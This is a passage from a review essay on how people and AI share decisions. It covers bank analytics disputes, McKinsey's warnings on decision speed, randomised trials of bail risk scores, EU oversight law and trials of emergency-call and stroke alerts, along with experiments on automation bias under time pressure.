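The researchers built a computer simulation to explore how much time and other resources conflict wastes. It is based on the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), which describes organisations with unclear goals and changing decision-makers. In the simulation, managers and data scientists solve problems by spending energy, which stands for any resource. Each person has a score for how strongly she holds to her group's way of reasoning. Higher scores in a team mean more conflict, which wastes energy.

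Joshi and Chakraborty report simulation results for five problems. The two teams that held least strongly to their own approaches had the most useful energy, at 787 and 775 units, while the two that held most strongly to them had the least, at 748 and 735. The researchers built the link between strong views and wasted energy into the simulation, so this pattern is not evidence that conflict slows real banks. In the simulation, conflict wasted between 3.7 and 8.5 units on each problem. Random inefficiencies, unrelated to disagreement, wasted more than conflict did on four of the five.

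The simulation doesn't measure how good the final decision is, so it captures the drawbacks of disagreement but none of the benefits. It also doesn't include AI, which the researchers plan to add in a later version. The observations at the banks are more useful because they show that two kinds of reasoning can conflict within a company before a model has produced any recommendation.

### Whether AI makes a company more rational

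*Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions* (Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond, 2020) challenges the idea that when managers and models reason differently, the model's way is simply more rational. Joshi and Chakraborty quote the paper's description of algorithms as "supercarriers" of formal rationality, meaning that algorithms spread rule-based calculation further than earlier tools could. Algorithms improve at their tasks and process vast amounts of data quickly, often in ways that even their programmers cannot follow. Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond warn that people's values can become embedded in a model and that people may then lose the ability to act on their own judgement.

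The 10% cut-off in the mortgage example shows how this could happen. Someone at the bank chose it, but once it is in the software, an officer may forget it was a choice and treat it as part of the calculation.

Jemielniak argues in *The Optimization Trap* (2026) that AI often makes organisations less rational even as it makes their predictions more accurate. He accepts that AI calculates better than people, but says a rational organisation must also notice when a case doesn't fit its categories and be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. He thinks AI weakens both abilities.

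A model can make mistakes by optimising a measurable substitute for the real goal. Jemielniak cites a US healthcare algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), that selected patients for extra care by using the cost of their past care to estimate how much they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The mistake was harder to notice because the algorithm predicted cost as its designers intended.

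AI can also leave out context. Jemielniak describes automated welfare systems in the United States that refused people who clearly qualified for help. A homeless applicant, for instance, might lack the fixed address that the form required. The software could only apply that requirement, while an experienced official could see that the form was at fault.

Automation bias then makes such errors harder to correct. Once a score becomes the normal starting point, only staff who disagree with it have to make a case. Jemielniak expects this to discourage people from asking whether the organisation has chosen the right target. He adds that staff may be blamed for results they lacked the time or information to change. An employee denied a promotion because of a score will also find the score harder to dispute than a manager's reasons.

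In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a reply to Jemielniak, Przegalinska agrees that all these problems are real but argues that he compares AI with an ideal of human judgement that few organisations meet. People ignored warnings and stuck to bad goals long before they had AI. She cites research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which the organisation's routines kept people from recognising that something was going wrong.

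She also thinks his picture of AI is out of date, because researchers have spent the past decade working on explanations, oversight and better ways for people and AI to collaborate. In her view, his examples show that organisations need better designs. The healthcare algorithm, for instance, should have used a better measure of need than cost.

Przegalinska's point about human judgement is her most convincing. Jemielniak claims that AI reduces rationality, but a list of AI failures cannot establish this without a comparison to how well people made the same decisions before. Her claim that he describes outdated AI is weaker. Research on how to design good systems does not show that companies have installed them, and explanations do not always help. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, written explanations led many inexperienced participants to abandon right answers for wrong ones.

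Neither paper draws on studies of the language models that many companies now use. Jemielniak says that AI systems cannot question whether someone has framed a problem correctly, and Przegalinska agrees that this is true of narrow systems built for one purpose. A language model can at least list objections to a goal when asked. Marx and colleagues similarly recommend having AI challenge the reasoning of people choosing a factory site. Managers may not ask for such objections, or act on them.

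Evidence could settle several parts of this dispute. Researchers can test how often staff follow a wrong score and check whether a substitute measure matches the real goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Przegalinska says it is an empirical question whether people and AI together are better or worse than people alone at questioning their own assumptions, and she considers the existing evidence mixed. One way to study this would be to compare similar bank branches before and after they adopted a model, counting how often managers revised a target and measuring how long a faulty one remained in use. To support Jemielniak's claim that the damage is frequent, researchers would need a broad sample of decisions rather than a collection of known failures.

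Experiments cannot settle what counts as a rational decision. If a rational decision must include asking whether the goal is worthwhile, more accurate prediction alone will never be enough.

### Faster analysis and slower decisions

The consultancy McKinsey has warned that AI may speed up analysis while slowing the decisions that depend on it. In October 2026, The Tribune's *AI-generated analysis may slow strategic decisions without human oversight* described a strategy team that had used AI to cut five weeks of financial analysis to less than two days. In November, The Tribune's *McKinsey warns AI-driven analysis could slow decision-making, weaken future leadership pipeline* described a junior team that produced its analysis 10 to 20 times faster and examined three to five times as many scenarios. The company's executives then took longer to review the results because they were unsure what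 assumptions and data the analysis was based on.

A decision can be faster overall even if the review takes longer. The strategy team saved about 23 of the 25 working days in its original five weeks. Suppose its executives used to spend 5 days reviewing an analysis and now spend 10. The total has still fallen from 30 working days to 12. The decision would take longer than before only if the review grew by more than 23 days. McKinsey says only that leaders who receive many inputs from opaque systems "may even make decisions more slowly than they used to".

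A larger volume of proposals could cause a much longer delay. Suppose an executive committee can consider four proposals a month, and its staff used to send it four. With AI, they send eight. After six months, 24 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait another six months for its turn. This delay arises without any disagreement with the AI, because the company has sped up the writing of proposals but not their review. Limiting the number of proposals would shorten the queue, but explaining each one more fully would not.

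The report also warns that people may become less inclined to question AI-generated findings. That would make decisions faster and more dangerous, whereas careful checking slows them, so evidence for one warning doesn't support the other. Both could still happen in the same company, for instance if executives examined the first few analyses closely and approved the rest without checking them.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, suggests that reviews might take longer because important conditions and doubts get lost as an analysis is passed along. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". For example, an analyst might find that a new factory will be profitable if electricity prices stay low. An AI summarises the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the executives read that the factory will be profitable. This can happen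 even if everyone does a competent job. The executives can then approve the factory without knowing about the condition, or spend days tracing the claim back to its source.

Hill argues that shorter reports would not necessarily help, although one page can state the crucial condition clearly and a hundred pages can bury it. Having the AI explain its reasoning would not be enough either, since a manager might leave the explanation out of the briefing. The theory suggests that companies should check which conditions are carried over from one document to the next. It is plausible, but Hill presents no data on how often conditions are lost or how long executives spend recovering them.

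The evidence for McKinsey's warning is also thin. The Tribune's articles give one unnamed company example each and do not explain how McKinsey chose its examples or whether it timed any decisions. They show that slower reviews can happen, but not that they are common. McKinsey also sells advice on the subject. Its recommendations include reserving senior executives' attention for uncertain, high-stakes decisions and automating routine ones within limits, much as MIT CISR's matrix does. McKinsey's *The decision dividend* describes decision-making as one of the largest and least visible costs of running a company, and presents AI as a way to reduce it. McKinsey could gain clients from the claim that AI makes decisions cheaper or from the claim that it makes them slower. That does not make either claim false, but both need support from a source with less to gain.

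Larger surveys of companies measure opinions more than decision times. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, and 50% said it helped them make better decisions. A person can be more productive while her company takes just as long to decide, particularly if she produces more work for someone else to check.

Organisations vary widely in how much AI output they check. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports on an earlier McKinsey survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed everything it produced before anyone used it. A similar share said employees checked no more than a fifth of it. Human review can't be a major cause of delay in organisations that review so little. However, the question covered outputs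 such as chatbot replies and marketing images as well as the analyses that executives read.

MIT CISR predicts that companies that assign decisions well will "move faster", but its study did not time any decisions from start to finish. A company could test this prediction by recording when a question arose, when the analysis was ready, when executives chose and when work began, both before and after it adopted AI. It would also have to record what held up each decision, to separate time in a queue from time that managers and data scientists spent arguing.

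## Judges with risk scores, and laws that require human oversight

In court, the law gives the decision to a judge and lists what she must consider, so the court can't reassign it the way a company's managers can. US judges often see a computed risk score before deciding whether to release someone the police have just arrested. Court records later show whether the people they released returned to court and whether the police arrested them again, so researchers can check both the judges' decisions and the scores.

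### What a score predicts and what a judge decides

At a first appearance hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrestee until the case ends, and on what conditions. Because the arrestee has not been convicted, there is wide agreement that judges should avoid jailing him at this stage unless release is risky enough. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), judges ordinarily consider the risk that the arrestee will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime.

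The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates both risks on a scale from 1 to 6 and adds a warning flag for violent crime. It uses a person's age and criminal record, including past failures to appear, but not race or sex. A second formula combines these scores with local policy, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to produce a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation was either cash bail (a deposit the arrestee must pay to be released) or a "signature bond" (a signed promise to return).

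Even a perfectly accurate risk score would not be enough for a judge to decide on bail. The score estimates what a person will do if he is released on a signature bond, but the judge has to decide whether bail would change that, and whether the change is worth the risk of jailing someone who can't pay. Suppose two men are both correctly scored as having a 30% chance of missing court. One loses track of dates, and the other is thinking of leaving the state. Bail might keep the second man in Wisconsin, while the first mainly needs a reminder.

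The judge in Dane County also had information that the PSA did not use. She had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes told her about the arrestee's job and family. She had to consider the arrestee's ties to the community, which the PSA also left out.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers tested the PSA in what Imai and colleagues believe was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

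*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The counts below come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
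| Share of cases in which they differed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The researchers report that the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when she had not seen it, and in 24.5% when she had. Seeing the recommendation therefore led her to agree with it in roughly one more case in eighteen. Her overrides were mostly lenient. She gave a signature bond in 48% of the cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, but set cash bail in only 11% of those where it recommended a signature bond.

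It is harder to tell whether the printout improved her decisions. As with refused loan applicants, nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation gets round this. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a mistake. So if the judge correctly gives signature bonds to one more person in every hundred, she must be wrongly setting bail for one fewer. This gives:

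change in mistakes = change in wrong signature bonds − change in right signature bonds

In the data Imai and colleagues used, 22.4% of cases without the printout ended in a signature bond for someone who went on to commit a new crime, compared with 21.3% of cases with it. Signature bonds for people who committed no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1% of cases. Mistakes therefore fell by less than two percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement either.

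Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. Whether that makes it worse than the judge depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge alone did better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who offends again. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the PSA did not come out ahead at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. A newer model might do better, but it would still have no information about the arrest unless someone gave it the police officer's account.

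In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues analyzed all the cases with two years of follow-up. They found that the PSA had shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, the share with signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. The share of people who committed a new crime did not change significantly (28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group), nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

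Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail rarely changes what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, a better score would have helped little. Even if it identified all 27 people in 100 who would commit a new crime, bail could stop only about five of them, and the judge wouldn't know which five.

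The trial's listed outcomes did not include the length of hearings, so it cannot show whether the printout slowed the court down. There was little reason to expect a delay, because the judge was free to ignore the recommendation, and doing so ended the disagreement.

### Most judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had long used a risk score. The law there lets judges consider only information that bears on the risk of misconduct before trial, so in principle they should not override the score to pursue other goals. Accuracy is therefore a fairer test of their overrides.

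A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her choices with releasing the 80 with the lowest scores. She does better than the algorithm only if the 80 she chooses commit less misconduct. The researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could base this on defendants released by other judges because cases reach judges more or less at random.

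Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Experience and political affiliation were similar in the two groups,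 but fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

If the city banned overrides, misconduct would probably fall, but the city would lose the benefit of judges who do better than the algorithm. To allow overrides only from those judges, it would need a reliable record of each judge's results, which takes many cases to build. It would also mean telling most judges that their discretion does harm, which is a lot to ask of a court.

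These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. The scores may differ in quality, but the studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a harsh cut-off could not count against the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which depended partly on a cut-off set by local policy. The PSA might recommend unnecessary bail less often if the county changed the cut-off, even with the same scores.

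### Leniency towards young offenders in Virginia

Virginia was the first US state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, according to the law review article *Judging Risk*. The state did this to allow alternative sentences for the drug and property offenders least likely to reoffend. The assessment is advisory, so judges may depart from it.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The working-paper version reports that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time. It also reports that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend.

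A 19-year-old's age raises his risk score, which counts in favor of a harsher sentence. A judge can know this and still give him a shorter one because she thinks youth makes him less to blame. The researchers think such leniency partly explains why reoffending did not fall. But it is a mistake only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. The legislature could decide how much youth should count, instead of leaving judges to decide in each case.

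*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also finds substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice.

### How EU law divides the work

The US courts in these studies let judges decide how much weight to give a risk score. The European Union has rules on the human role in automated decisions, and they apply well beyond courts.

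Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive covers most criminal justice and contains a similar rule.

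Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if a bank's software rejects a mortgage application by itself. If an officer signs the rejection, the bank can argue that a person decided, even if she habitually approves whatever the software proposes.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA withheld details, arguing that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy, because the lender could not explain the score, and the agency could explain it but would not count as the decision-maker.

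The court set no percentage for drawing strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement would be weak evidence by itself that officers rely on the score, since the judge in Dane County agreed with the PSA in 70% of the cases where she had not seen it. Showing that a score drives decisions would require comparing what officers decide with and without it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and some tools that assist judges, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough. It also doesn't set a test for how well overseers catch mistakes.

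Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. As of early October 2026, the duties are set to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

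### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. He argues that the policies assume people can do the oversight required of them, but most research suggests they cannot do it reliably. An article by Hindi (2025) quotes him giving two reasons: reviewers often have many cases and little time, and there is no obvious reason to expect people who are bad at making statistical predictions to be good at evaluating a computer's.

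Green thinks this does more harm than a merely useless rule would. An agency can adopt a faulty or unfair algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

The bail studies partly support him. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made results worse when they overrode the algorithm. The judge in Dane County did not reliably choose the right recommendations to override, but she still set less unnecessary bail than she would have by always following the PSA. She may have done this by deciding cases much as she always had, without spotting errors in particular scores, but arrestees who went home without paying still benefited.

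Dane County also shows how officials can adopt a tool before they know whether it works. A memo by county manager Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. The final results came out four years later. But the county had agreed to a randomised trial, which few places do, and the PSA turned out to do no measurable harm.

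Green opposes both banning algorithms and leaving them to decide alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This process would delay adopting an algorithm but would not make each case take longer.

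### What a human decision-maker provides besides accuracy

A judge can give reasons, a defendant can dispute them, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Imai (2025), in a talk on the Dane County trial, suggested that people may keep humans in charge of high-stakes decisions because they want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". Green accepts much of this, writing that automated decisions threaten due process because the people affected often get no notice and no real chance to challenge them. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, add that decisions about people raise moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle, although they agree that people often review algorithmic output badly.

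Accuracy studies do not measure these benefits. Suppose a judge says she is setting bail because of a missed court date, and the defendant shows that he was in hospital that day. He has corrected the record and had a hearing he can consider fair. A study of bail accuracy would measure only whether he later missed court or committed a crime.

The argument works only if the judge can explain the decision. She can do so with the PSA because the printout lists the facts behind each score, but with an opaque tool like those at Urbanside, she could not say why a score was high.

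A score can also weaken accountability. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a mistake does less harm to a judge who can blame it partly on the recommendation. Green worries about the reverse, that a junior official will take the blame for a system she did not choose. Both could be true of different people, and in either case, having a person in the loop does not ensure that the right person answers for the decision.

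The case for reasons and appeals therefore supports a narrower duty than many oversight rules impose. Under this duty, a named person must be able to explain a decision and have the power to change it when someone objects. That person need not be good at spotting the algorithm's errors unprompted, which is the ability Green doubts. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 is close to this duty. Researchers could test how well that right works by recording how many people object, how often a reviewer changes the result and how long the review takes. Review time matters a great deal in bail cases, because an appeal that takes months is of little use to someone jailed until trial.

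## Emergency calls and other clinical decisions under time pressure

Someone whose heart has stopped can die within minutes if nobody recognises it, so AI that spots danger sooner than a person could help in emergencies. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, software recognised cardiac arrests faster than emergency dispatchers did, but its alerts did not make the dispatchers any faster. In Houston, AI alerts about strokes did lead to earlier treatment.

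### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Nurses and paramedics answer Copenhagen's medical emergency calls. A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest sends an ambulance and a doctor, and tells the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing on the patient's chest to keep blood moving. Between September 2018 and December 2019, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software that listened to these calls (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who accepted it were supposed to send the ambulance and the doctor immediately. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What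 Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

The software flagged 5,242 eligible calls, and the researchers randomly selected which alerts the dispatchers would see. The software also recorded when each hidden alert would have appeared. The researchers then checked the calls against Denmark's cardiac arrest register. They excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

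| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the software's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time until CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

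Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one they couldn't. Chance could explain this difference and all the others between the two groups.

The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. It compared only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests among them without help. Even perfect alerts could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have trained the dispatchers more.

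The trial also used software that predates today's language models. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, still describes clear potential for machine learning in recognizing cardiac arrests, because dispatchers miss up to 25% of them during the first call. Part of its evidence is an analysis of 108,607 recorded calls from Copenhagen. Recordings can show how often software would have been right, but not whether a dispatcher would have acted on its alerts.

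### Why the dispatchers were no faster

Most of the alerts were false. About 18% of the calls with an alert concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest, which was about 27 times the share among all the calls that the software processed (fewer than one in a hundred). When dispatchers themselves judged that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 56% of the time.

A dispatcher who sees such an alert has good reason to keep questioning the caller. She is already trying to find out whether the patient's heart has stopped, and the alert provides none of the details she is asking for. It also gives her nothing to check, unlike the circles that the chest radiologists at Urbanside could examine on a scan.

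Whether she should wait depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a cardiac arrest. It is better to send the full response immediately if:

p × harm from waiting > (1 − p) × cost of a needless response

When 18% of alerts are correct, acting on an alert immediately is worthwhile only if waiting 20 seconds in a real arrest is at least 4.6 times as bad as a needless response. If half the alerts were correct, waiting would only have to be as bad as a needless response. Blomberg and colleagues therefore recommend reducing false alerts.

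Obeying every alert might still have been worthwhile. The researchers calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, and that in the group with visible alerts they would have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner. The service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which a city with ambulances to spare might accept. A dispatcher handling one call is poorly placed to make this trade-off, but the service could make it in advance and tell dispatchers which alerts to obey.

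### Stroke alerts in Houston

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot through a tube inserted into an artery, but the treatment works less well the longer the patient waits. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested AI alerts for these strokes at four Houston-area hospitals from January 2021 to February 2022. The software, made by Viz.ai, analysed a scan of the brain's arteries and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, usually in less than five minutes. Team members could then view the scan and message one another in the same app.

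The hospitals switched on the alerts one at a time, in a design called a stepped-wedge trial. The researchers chose the order at random, except that a large teaching hospital went last because it needed longer to prepare. The staggered start dates helped the researchers distinguish the effect of the alerts from any general improvement over the year.

Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity, the researchers estimated a reduction of 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the reduction came after the scan began.

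The alerts did not significantly shorten the wait for a clot-dissolving drug, which some patients also received. This makes sense, because doctors can give the drug without first checking for a blocked large artery or assembling a team to remove the clot.

Three differences from Copenhagen probably explain why these alerts saved time. The stroke alerts went to the whole team, including people who might not yet have known about the patient, whereas the Copenhagen dispatcher was already on the phone about the emergency. A doctor could verify a stroke alert by opening the scan on her phone, while the dispatcher had to keep questioning a frightened caller. The stroke alerts also often arrived before the scan was available on the hospital's usual viewing system, so doctors didn't have to wait for it there.

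Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a scan reaches the radiologist's screen after 10 minutes. She takes five minutes to read it and five more to phone everyone who is needed, so the team starts preparing at minute 20. With the AI, everyone gets an alert at minute 5, without waiting for phone calls. A doctor then takes two minutes to check the scan and verify the AI's finding, and the team starts at minute 7.

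In this example, group messaging would have saved five minutes without any AI, because the radiologist could have alerted everyone at minute 15. The Houston hospitals introduced the alerts and the messaging together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that staff may have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alerts and follow the case.

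The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it does not show how much time staff spent on false alerts. The benefit to patients is also uncertain. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but the researchers could not explain such a large drop and noted other differences between the groups, such as where the clots were. They found no clear difference in disability after 90 days, although the trial was probably too small to detect one.

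Other studies of the same software also report faster treatment. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes a study of 262 patients by Field and colleagues (2023). After the software was introduced, the time from a patient's arrival to the procedure fell by 15 minutes, and transfers from smaller hospitals that used it became 37 minutes faster. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement among 222 patients at one hospital, though one member of the research team works for Viz.ai. Both studies compared patients before and after the software was introduced. This is weaker evidence than the Houston trial, because hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster and might have improved anyway.

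### Experiments with a timer on the screen

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) varied how much time people had to decide, which neither trial did. Participants played an online game about treating sick aliens, in which they had to work out the best medicine from a list of symptoms and rules. They scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a wrong one. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and would have averaged 0.70 by itself.

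In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the timer turned red and began counting below zero, but nothing else happened. The measure of over-reliance also included following a second-best recommendation.

| AI advice | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
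|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure reduced people's accuracy much less when they had the AI's advice. Timers lowered scores by 0.03 for people with advice and by 0.15 for those without it. But people who saw the advice from the start followed much more of the AI's bad advice when they were in a hurry.

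Under time pressure, people asked to answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per alien, and their scores were not significantly better. At the speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice immediately would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, earning 22 points and losing nearly 8 through mistakes. Someone who answered first would treat about 22, earning 17 points and losing about 5. Answering first is better only if losing a point does at least twice as much harm as earning one does good. That could be true of prescribing a dangerous drug, but probably not of sorting routine cases.

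People also differed in how much they over-relied on the AI, and their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted that in the second. Only the less reliant half of the participants achieved complementarity. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, making the more reliant participants answer before seeing the AI's advice raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. It mostly slowed the others down. A hospital could in principle use the slower method only for staff who need it, but it would first have to identify them.

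An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests that time pressure can affect how people work even after it ends. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with timers, they stayed fast without them. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people had learned a quicker way to do the task and kept using it.

Which part of a decision has to be fast also matters. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a case before seeing the AI's suggestion from the time they had to reconsider afterwards. The effects of shortening the first period varied by task. When people had longer to reconsider, they were more likely to follow the AI, although they tended to keep their first answer.

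One possible explanation for both sets of results is that people under time pressure tend to keep the answer they already have. If the AI's advice appears with the problem, that answer is likely to be the AI's, and hurrying leads to over-reliance. If people have already chosen for themselves, hurrying leaves them less time to change their minds, and they may ignore good advice. If so, a hospital that requires doctors to decide before seeing the AI's result would need to give them time to use it.

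### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals can over-rely on AI too. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each person judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

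The AI improved people's estimates overall. Without AI, their estimates missed by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had no countdown and 15.3 when they did. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. People also moved closer to the AI's estimate when they had a countdown.

Estimates improved on average with AI, but the AI misled people slightly more often than it helped them judge whether a sample was suitable for genetic testing. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that line. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right without AI followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's estimate corrected someone who had been wrong.

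Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A person who estimates 24% one day might say 26% two weeks later, and the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI.

The AI misled 19 people with the countdown and 19 without it, but their errors were larger with it, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. These averages come from few cases with widely varying errors, so they are weak evidence that hurrying makes the AI's mistakes more damaging. Rosbach and colleagues also say that a ten-second countdown is unlike a pathologist's real deadline, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

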